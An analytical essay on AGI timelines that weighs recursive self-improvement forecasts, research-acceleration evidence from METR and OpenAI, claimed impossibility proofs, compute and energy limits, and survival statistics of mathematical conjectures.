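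In 2025 Byrnes disputed Bouchard's claim that a new approach to AI was extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI within seven years. Byrnes noted that in 2018 large language models were an obscure idea from a paper or two, and AI couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later language models were passing doctoral exams and solving olympiad problems, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018. He added that the next approach would start with far more computing power and better software tools, though another participant in the discussion pointed out that many of those tools suit only current methods.

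Bouchard replied that seven years of language models had produced a lot of progress but no AGI, so the comparison shows how fast AI can improve but not that seven years is enough to reach AGI. Other comparisons give much longer times. Bouchard counted 41 years from the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, to its breakthrough in image recognition. LeCun published his own plan for human-level AI in 2022, and two years later he said it would take at least another decade.

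Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Byrnes accepts that the full path from first paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years, and the right idea might already be ten years old. He counts from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore, and guesses that AGI would follow zero to two years later.

Byrnes is right that "extremely unlikely" was too strong. Bouchard described it as an intuition and offered no mechanism that would rule out seven years. But the 2018 comparison is a weak basis for a high probability, because Byrnes chose language models knowing that they had succeeded. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues presented in 2017 as a better way for computers to see, looked at least as promising in 2018 and have had little influence since. Byrnes's view is also hard to test in advance. If the key algorithm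 stays obscure until shortly before AGI, he would see no progress until then, just as he would if no such algorithm existed.

### AI that does AI research

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has summed up the feedback argument in three sentences, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. There is a number that is lower for better models, clever ideas make it lower, and better models are better at having clever ideas. The full argument for a sudden solution needs a little more:

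1. AI systems take over AI research, including the choice of which ideas to test.
2. They improve AI, which makes the research faster still.
3. These gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, even with a fixed supply of chips (the weakest link).
4. The extra research solves the missing abilities at about the same time.

Forecasters describe the third step with a number called r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of chips can do. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce.

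Suppose r is 2. Cumulative effort then has to grow only 1.41 times for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. A workforce twice as large finishes it in 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, and the doubled workforce needs twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so progress speeds up. When r is below 1, progress continues but gets slower and slower. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

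| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 96 months | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r stayed above 1 forever, efficiency would become infinite within a finite time, so r has to fall at some point.

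A sudden solution may need much less than a thousandfold gain. For six independent problems, each with a 5 percent hazard rate, the rates would have to rise about fourteenfold to give an even chance of a sudden solution. If hazard rates rise in proportion to the research workforce, four doublings of the workforce are enough. These take 20 months when r is 1.2, 32 months when it is 0.8, and seven and a half years when it is 0.5. So a sudden solution doesn't require r to exceed 1, as long as the first few doublings come quickly.

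Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil and two colleagues, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated it from the histories of several kinds of software. They got roughly 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. At 0.4 each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, so their range includes both a rapid acceleration and a quick end to it.

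### Chips, experiments and judgment

These estimates may also be too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips, since human researchers had access to growing computing power during the periods the estimates cover. AI systems doing research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. Suppose doubling the AI workforce without adding chips produces only 1.41 times as much research. Then r has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up, and with r at 1.2 each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before.

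Supporters of the feedback argument reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That works if small experiments are informative about large models. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI laboratories to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They found that researchers can replace chips fairly well in a model that ignores the size of the experiments. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI systems, they found that extra researchers are of little use without extra chips, and vice versa. The data aren't enough to determine which model is right.

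Some experiments take a long time no matter how many chips are available. To find out whether a system still remembers its training after six months in an office, researchers may have to wait six months. This especially affects research on learning on the job and long-range planning, although simulations could shorten the wait.

Another objection is that AI research may be hard to automate. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text or the time a system needs to master a new video game. He and a student, Jerry Han, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter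 text and generate artificial text. Patel takes this as good news for automation because machine learning researchers can do such work without expertise in other fields. The finding is less reassuring about abilities such as learning on the job, where it isn't clear what text to filter or generate.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, stressed the importance of judgment when Patel interviewed him with Millidge in September. He said that models can write far more code than a person but don't make a researcher a hundred times as productive, because their weaker abilities slow the work down.

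OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports both sides. From March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. But success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users, and humans remained central. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam adds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts implied.

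An experiment by METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, was less encouraging, although newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. The best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. No model remained better value than human researchers beyond about $3,300 of spending.

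### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Pachocki's essay included the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. The drop from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76, the loss at which OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematical results began, would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the new rate.

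OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in a smaller part to automation, although it looks like the feedback loop at work. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, two years of human work and a backlog of unused computing power took effect together. If that is right, the acceleration is a one-time gain, and loss should soon fall more slowly. Pachocki expects the opposite, and thinks many advances in training could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

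The measurement might be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Two broader indices of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that the measures differ because models vary in how well they use several output tokens. This is plausible because loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, but METR presents it only as a hypothesis.

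Kaplan provides better evidence that software can improve without more chips. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. He also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because finding a more efficient algorithm can take many experiments, even if the final model needs few chips to train. His statements support the claim that research has large returns, but they don't show that the returns would stay large if the supply of chips were fixed.

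METR also studied Anthropic directly and found that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says the analysis of bottlenecks was among the missing parts.

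Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models but its coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025, and both speedups might be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made a year later. The next year or so should help decide between the explanations, because progress should keep accelerating if AI assistance is the cause and hold steady at the new speed if the gain was one-time.

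Even if METR is right about the cause, a twofold speed-up is much smaller than the fourteenfold one in the earlier example. Doubling the hazard rate of each of six independent problems from 5 to 10 percent raises the chance of a sudden solution to only about 0.1 percent. The feedback argument therefore depends mostly on acceleration that hasn't happened yet.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

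Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Both take rapid progress seriously, and Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year. Their odds for an intelligence explosion before 2029 differ mainly because they disagree about the third step of the feedback argument.

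Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could improve themselves by many factors of ten. He doesn't rule it out, but thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence. A feedback loop that ended after a few doublings would be compatible with his view and could still supply several of the missing abilities.

Kokotajlo thinks that AI companies are close to automating the whole research process, perhaps in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current limitations such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. In his account, automated research would produce the missing abilities, so AI doesn't need them to start doing the research.

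Automating AI research may require solving some of these problems first, though. A human researcher spends months on a project, learns from failed experiments and drops an idea when the early results look wrong. If AI can't take over research without learning on the job and planning over long periods, people will have to solve those two problems themselves, and the feedback loop can speed up only the rest. Patel thinks narrower systems will be enough because so much of AI research has measurable results. OpenAI's agents already do nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, though they have neither ability at human level. But none of those tasks required them to remember what they had learned the month before.

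## Proofs and limits said to rule general AI out

Three well-known arguments are meant to show that general AI is impossible in principle. If any of them is right, no common cause could bring it about. Other arguments apply only to today's methods, or to the supply of data, chips, electricity and money.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the oldest of these arguments in 1961, and *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his version. It uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply mechanically to produce theorems. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". A consistent system can't prove that sentence, so the sentence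 is true. Lucas concluded that minds are not machines:

1. A computer that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no computer can match a human mathematician.

The third step is flawed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that the mathematician can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Nobody could tell this by inspecting a program with a trillion parameters, or a brain. People are also poor judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

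The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. He imagined a mathematician who supposes "I am F", where F covers every method of proof that humans can use. She trusts her own methods, so on this supposition she also trusts F. She can then see that a certain Gödel sentence is true, though F and the supposition together can't prove it. Penrose blamed this contradiction on the supposition. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the fault lies in her certainty that her methods never go wrong. That certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine.

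The argument would matter little for AGI even if it worked, because no human job includes proving the Gödel sentence of one's own mind. Penrose also allows that thinking may be some sort of computation that a standard computer cannot perform, as *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) notes. In that case, engineers might still build an AI that used the same physics as the brain.

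### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. They claim that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. Complex systems in their sense, which also include the weather and the stock market, exchange energy with their surroundings, change their own parts and boundaries, and magnify small differences into large ones.

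The formal core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the long-run average for one case equals the average over many cases. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler has about as many good rounds as bad ones and so loses about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. If every gambler starts with $100, after 100 rounds the average is over $13,000 and the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

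Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a related problem. Its guarantees hold only if the situations a system meets after training come from the same distribution as its training data, and human life changes too much for that. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantees lapse, but a system may still work without them, as people do.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, similarly asks whether people really cope with complex events such as hurricanes and stock market crashes. To the extent that they do, they rely on flawed approximations, and computer models of hurricanes are among the best tools they have. If flawed models are enough for people, AI doesn't need perfect ones. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. But they don't identify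 anything the brain does in such cases that a computer could not.

Simon also says that "modeling the brain" can mean either copying a particular person's mind or building a new system with human-level intelligence, and AGI needs only the latter. Similarly, predicting where a particular hurricane will make landfall is very hard, but a simulation can produce a realistic hurricane without matching any real one. The new system need not be as complex as a brain. If complexity did matter, Simon thinks computers could probably supply it, since training a neural network already has several of the features that Landgrebe and Smith list.

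In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics. They come close to granting this in their 2026 paper, where they accept that the brain is purely physical and don't claim that its behavior would be uncomputable if someone knew the equations. They argue instead that nobody can obtain the equations or measure the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. That is surely true, but developers didn't have equations for English conversation either. They trained networks on examples, and the training found parameters that worked.

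Conversation was the test case in an earlier version of the argument. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI must be able to emulate human dialogue, that no mathematical model of dialogue can exist, and that AGI is therefore impossible. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is too short to test everything dialogue involves, but that rate is much higher than one would expect if no model of dialogue were possible.

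The 2026 paper contains a new prediction that AI will fail on sequences of text absent from its training material. The original mathematical proofs that AI systems produced this year are long sequences of that kind. Landgrebe and Smith also criticize popular AI tests, partly because the questions have leaked into training data. They concede that a faulty test can't show that an ability is missing, let alone impossible.

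### A theorem about learning human behavior

The most technical of the three arguments comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behavior could exist. They claim that finding such a program from data is intractable, meaning the work grows explosively with the size of the problem. If a task takes 2^n steps, a computer that does a billion steps a second needs 13 days when n is 50 and 40 trillion years when n is 100.

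They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as desired of a situation and what a person did in it. The data are perfect, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than chance:

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviors, B_s is the set of behaviors that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The method doesn't have to succeed every time.

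The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a source of strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science.
3. Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors".
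4. Run the method many times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is no such program.
5. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything like a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that present AI systems are "decoys".

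*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies to the third step. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behavior, but the proof allows examples from any source that a fast program can imitate, including ones that look nothing like human behavior. A method could work well on human behavior and fail on some of the others. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

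Guerzhoy illustrates the error by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that perfect data and a low bar made Ingenia's problem easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they also made it harder by requiring a method that works for any source. This is a decisive objection to the published proof. The low bar is also a problem, because language models already choose a plausible next word in human writing far more often than a random pick from the dictionary would, even after very long passages.

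According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of human behavior, which nobody has. The repair would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that learned ImageNet had a design that suited natural images, and a suitable design for human behavior might exist too. Another option is to prove that some part of human behavior is unlearnable, but it would have to be a part that AGI needs to learn. No method can learn to predict messages that people encrypt with a secret random key, for instance, but AGI doesn't need to. Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people, and an AGI could do the same work differently.

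### What the brain's existence leaves open

A common reply to all such arguments is that brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so the laws of physics must permit it. This is correct, but it refutes less than it seems to, because none of these authors claims that intelligence is beyond physics. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, describe themselves as strict materialists.

The argument from brains to computers also needs the premise that a computer can simulate any physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind in 1985, with a quantum computer as the universal simulator. Landgrebe and Smith rightly call it a conjecture, but the evidence favors it, at least for the purposes of AGI. Nobody has found a brain process that thinking depends on and computers can't simulate, and ordinary computers now do many things that once required a brain.

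Even if a program for general AI exists, finding it might be hopeless. Guerzhoy argues against this by pointing out that a physical process on Earth produced creatures that can use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either intractable problems are easier than nearly all computer scientists believe, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He prefers the first explanation. But he notes that a selection effect, like the one in Carter's work on evolution, could explain the second, because observers exist only where the unlikely event took place, however rare such places are. Human existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to find.

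It may also be impossible to understand the brain well enough to copy its design. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that under certain conditions complexity could make it impossible to explain the mind in terms of its physical parts, even if the mind consists of nothing else. That wouldn't stop developers from training systems they can't explain, which is how they build AI today.

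The brain is an even weaker guide to how much computation general AI would need. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. Over 30 years that comes to about 10^24 operations, less than the training of GPT-4 took. But a newborn's brain is the product of a very long search by evolution. Ajeya Cotra estimated, also in 2020, that repeating that search would take around 10^41 operations, a million billion times the 10^26 that Anthropic rarely exceeded in 2026. An engineer who found a learning method as good as the brain's might need only about 10^24 operations, but no foreseeable technology could supply the 10^41 needed to repeat evolution.

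### Limits of language models

Arguments that current methods face a barrier are easier to test, and some have failed quickly. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly the following year.

Proofs that language models must sometimes state falsehoods are more solid. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published one that uses a classic method. The proof lists all the models that a program could generate and defines the correct answers to differ from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, so every model on the list gets something wrong. The result is sound, but it applies equally to any other kind of computer program, and it does not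 establish how often a model errs on questions that people ask.

In 2025 Adam Kalai and three colleagues published a result that does give an error rate. It covers arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, which nobody can work out from other knowledge. If a fifth of these facts appear only once in the training text, a model that has only been trained to predict text should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The figure applies to models that always answer, and Kalai and his colleagues stress that a model can avoid such errors by saying it doesn't know. They blame the usual tests, which give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer and so reward guessing. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost nine, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90 percent sure.

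These theorems rule out a model that answers every question and is always right, but they don't show that the reliability current models lack is out of reach. When a model doing bookkeeping invents a figure, the right one is on the invoice it was given, and no theorem implies that the model must misread it. A practical problem remains, since a model that abstains has to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

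Another argument is that current models can't learn on the job after release. Such learning requires a lasting change, the argument goes, but developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives AlphaStar as an example. Some top StarCraft II players suspected that its win rate leveled off because the few hundred players at its level in each region kept meeting it and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar stayed the same. Bouchard, who tells the story, thinks that a best-of-five match favors the AI but that a hundred games over a month would favor the human.

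But the weights are only part of a system. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues trained a neural network that could then learn new mathematical functions from examples without changing its weights. It stored what it learned in its changing internal activity. A language model can likewise pick up a task from its prompt, and its harness can save notes for the next day. In principle, a fixed program with enough memory can run any learning algorithm. Whether notes can replace the feel for a job that a worker develops over months still has to be tested.

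Developers also don't have to keep the weights fixed. They could update them every night, though they would have to prevent the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. Bouchard argues that AI would learn too slowly even then, and estimates that people learn StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar did. That is a serious objection to AlphaStar's method of learning, but it doesn't apply to a model that learns a task from three examples in its prompt, because that model uses a different method.

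### Data, chips, electricity and money

For about 15 years, developers have increased the computing power they use to train the largest models more than fourfold a year. Chips get only about 35 percent better each year for the same price, so spending has had to roughly triple each year. If the cost of a $1 billion training run tripled every year, it would reach $59 trillion after ten years, about half of the world's annual economic output. Growth in computing power will therefore slow at some point, and a common forecast puts this around 2030.

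In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, allowing about 2 × 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. The supply of chips and data would have allowed several times more. In a 2025 study with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch expected the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

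In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, mostly because of AI. The 2030 figure is an average of 114 gigawatts, and the largest run would take between 4 and 14 percent of that while it lasted. The main constraints the agency sees are slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity, which can all be solved with money and time.

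Training data are scarcer in some fields than in others. Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They can generate more training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* points to skills for which this is difficult. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy exist because sessions are confidential, and business negotiations also happen in private. An AI that needs thousands of times more examples than a trainee therapist would never get them. This limit would disappear if AI could learn from few examples, so it is a consequence of one of the missing abilities.

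Bouchard also relies on Toby Ord's 2025 estimate that AI companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold. This at most doubled the total cost of training a model, because reinforcement learning had started as such a small part of it. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. According to Bouchard's essay, it would take a million data centers and five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year. The benefit would be modest, because Ord found that reinforcement learning had to grow 10,000-fold to improve results as much as letting a model run 100 times longer before answering.

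The calculation is a strong argument against reaching AGI by simply repeating the last scale-up, but it leaves out better algorithms, so it is a poor guide to how far reinforcement learning can go. If researchers tripled the efficiency of this training every year, they would get a millionfold gain in 13 years without more electricity. Nobody knows whether they can keep that up, but algorithms mattered more than computing power in Kaplan's account of 2026, which makes it hard to treat efficiency as fixed.

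A slowdown around 2030 would still matter a lot. If computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, the next 10,000-fold increase will take less than seven years. If spending stopped growing and only the chips improved, it would take 31 years. Adding a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms would shorten these times to just under four and just under seven years, respectively. But researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so that gain might shrink too.

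If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, the chance of solving each remaining problem in a given year could well fall, so forecasters shouldn't assume the pace of the 2020s will continue. This makes a long delay more likely, but not permanent, because chips and power plants keep accumulating even when their growth slows.

### What would count as evidence for "never"

In 1936, Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof is a good model of an impossibility result because it defines the task exactly and covers every possible program. It doesn't rule out AGI, since people can't do the task either. A proof that AGI is impossible would have to be as precise about a task that people can do.

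It would also have to rest on reasoning that doesn't rule out things computers already do, a test that the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues failed. And the failures it predicts would have to be large enough to matter in ordinary work. A proof that every AI makes one mistake in a trillion decisions, or fails at problems too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, would not rule out AGI.

Neuroscience could instead provide real support for Penrose if experimenters found a physical process in neurons that no computer can simulate, and showed that people lose the ability to plan or learn when it is blocked. Even then, computers might be able to plan in some other way, and engineers might be able to build the process into a machine.

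Landgrebe and Smith propose a more practical test, which uses tasks that developers haven't seen and continually replaces them so that nobody can train for them. Failure by one generation of models would be only weak evidence that general AI is impossible. If very different designs kept failing at the same ability for decades, while computing power grew and people still found the tasks easy, the case for a barrier in principle would slowly get stronger.

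## How long open problems last and how often technology jumps

AI researchers have worked on most of the missing abilities for decades without fully achieving them. How much that should lower hopes for the next decade depends on how long hard problems usually stay open and whether old problems are less likely to be solved than new ones. Mathematics has the best records, because mathematicians usually know when a conjecture (a statement not yet proved or disproved) was posed and when it was settled.

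### The lifetimes of conjectures

In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. It checked the list again in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) turns the dates into a survival curve, which shows the share of conjectures still open a given number of years after they were posed.

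Conjectures that are still open complicate the estimate because nobody knows how long they will stay open. Leaving them out would make conjectures look easier to settle than they are. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open conjecture up to its present age and then drops it from the calculation. If 100 conjectures were still open after 40 years and mathematicians settled two of them in the following year, the estimated share still open falls by 2 percent of its previous value.

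An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits Bergal's data closely. Half of the conjectures last longer than 117 years, and a quarter last longer than 234. Each open conjecture therefore has a hazard rate of about 0.6 percent a year, or about a 6 percent chance of being solved in any given decade. If six independent problems each had that rate, solving all of them would take over 400 years on average.

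A constant hazard rate produces this kind of curve, so at face value the study implies that a problem's age doesn't predict how much longer it will stay open. A conjecture that has been open for 150 years would be as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. But Bergal didn't separately test whether age matters, and warns that the later part of the curve rests on few data points.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had already done a similar study with Wikipedia's list, using the 144 conjectures for which they found firm dates, 60 of them solved and 84 open. Their best simple model gave each open conjecture a constant 1 percent chance of being solved each year. That implies an average wait of 100 years, compared with 169 years in the other study, which used much the same source. They also tried three other distributions,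 including some in which the yearly chance eventually falls as a conjecture ages, and these fitted about equally well. One reason is that the number of new conjectures has tripled about every 55 years, so most are young and there is little data on how often old ones are solved.

Hisano and Sornette also gave a 41 percent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. P versus NP, which is still open, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A rate of 1 percent a year gives 41 percent over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely. But 41 of those years had already passed. If the hazard rate is constant, only the remaining 12 years count, and the chance was 11 percent. Allowing for the growing number of mathematicians, as Hisano and Sornette also meant to do, would add just a point or two.

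### Constant odds or unknown difficulty

An open problem's age is irrelevant to forecasting when it will be solved only if its chance of being solved each year is constant and forecasters know that chance, which in practice nobody does. Easy problems tend to be solved early, so those still open after fifty years are mostly hard.

Suppose there are 1,000 open problems. Half are easy, with a 10 percent chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 1 percent chance, but nobody can tell which are which.

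| Years open | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Chance that a remaining problem falls next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 174 | 452 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 21 | 370 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 3 | 303 | 1.1% |

The average wait someone should expect for a remaining problem has risen from 55 years at the start to 95 years after three decades. This is only because the mix of remaining problems has changed, as no individual problem has become harder.

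In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) works out a general version in which every constant rate of solution from zero to some maximum is equally likely. The median remaining wait then approaches the time already passed. A problem open for 50 years has an even chance of lasting another 50, and a 17 percent chance of being solved within ten. At that age, treating the difficulty as unknown gives a more hopeful forecast than the conjecture data do. This pattern holds only if rates can be very close to zero. If every problem has at least a 1 percent chance each year, as in the table, the odds stop getting worse once the easy problems have been solved.

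The conjecture data could easily hide such an effect, because a conjecture settled within a year rarely becomes famous. If Wikipedia mentioned only problems that had been open for at least 30 years, the list would start with 21 easy problems and 370 hard ones, and its survival curve would be hard to tell from an exponential. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures with lifetimes of a few years or decades are missing. The good fit of a constant rate is therefore weak evidence that age makes no difference.

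Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, saw a conflict between the constant rate and a rule that assumes people come across a problem at a random moment in its life. Under that rule, a 100-year-old conjecture has a 67 percent chance of lasting at least 50 more years. Lipton and Regan contrasted this with 36 percent, which comes from a hazard rate of 2 percent a year. But 2 percent is the yearly growth in the number of new conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's paper. Their solution rate of 1 percent gives a 61 percent chance, so the two approaches nearly agree at this age. The two approaches conflict for younger and much older problems. The random-moment rule gives a 20-year-old conjecture a 29 percent chance of lasting another 50 years and a 400-year-old one an 89 percent chance, while the constant rate gives 61 percent for both.

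The longer a problem goes unsolved, the more likely it is to be impossible in principle, but that likelihood rises slowly. If ten of the 1,000 problems were impossible, they would make up 1 percent at the start and about 3 percent of those still unsolved after 50 years.

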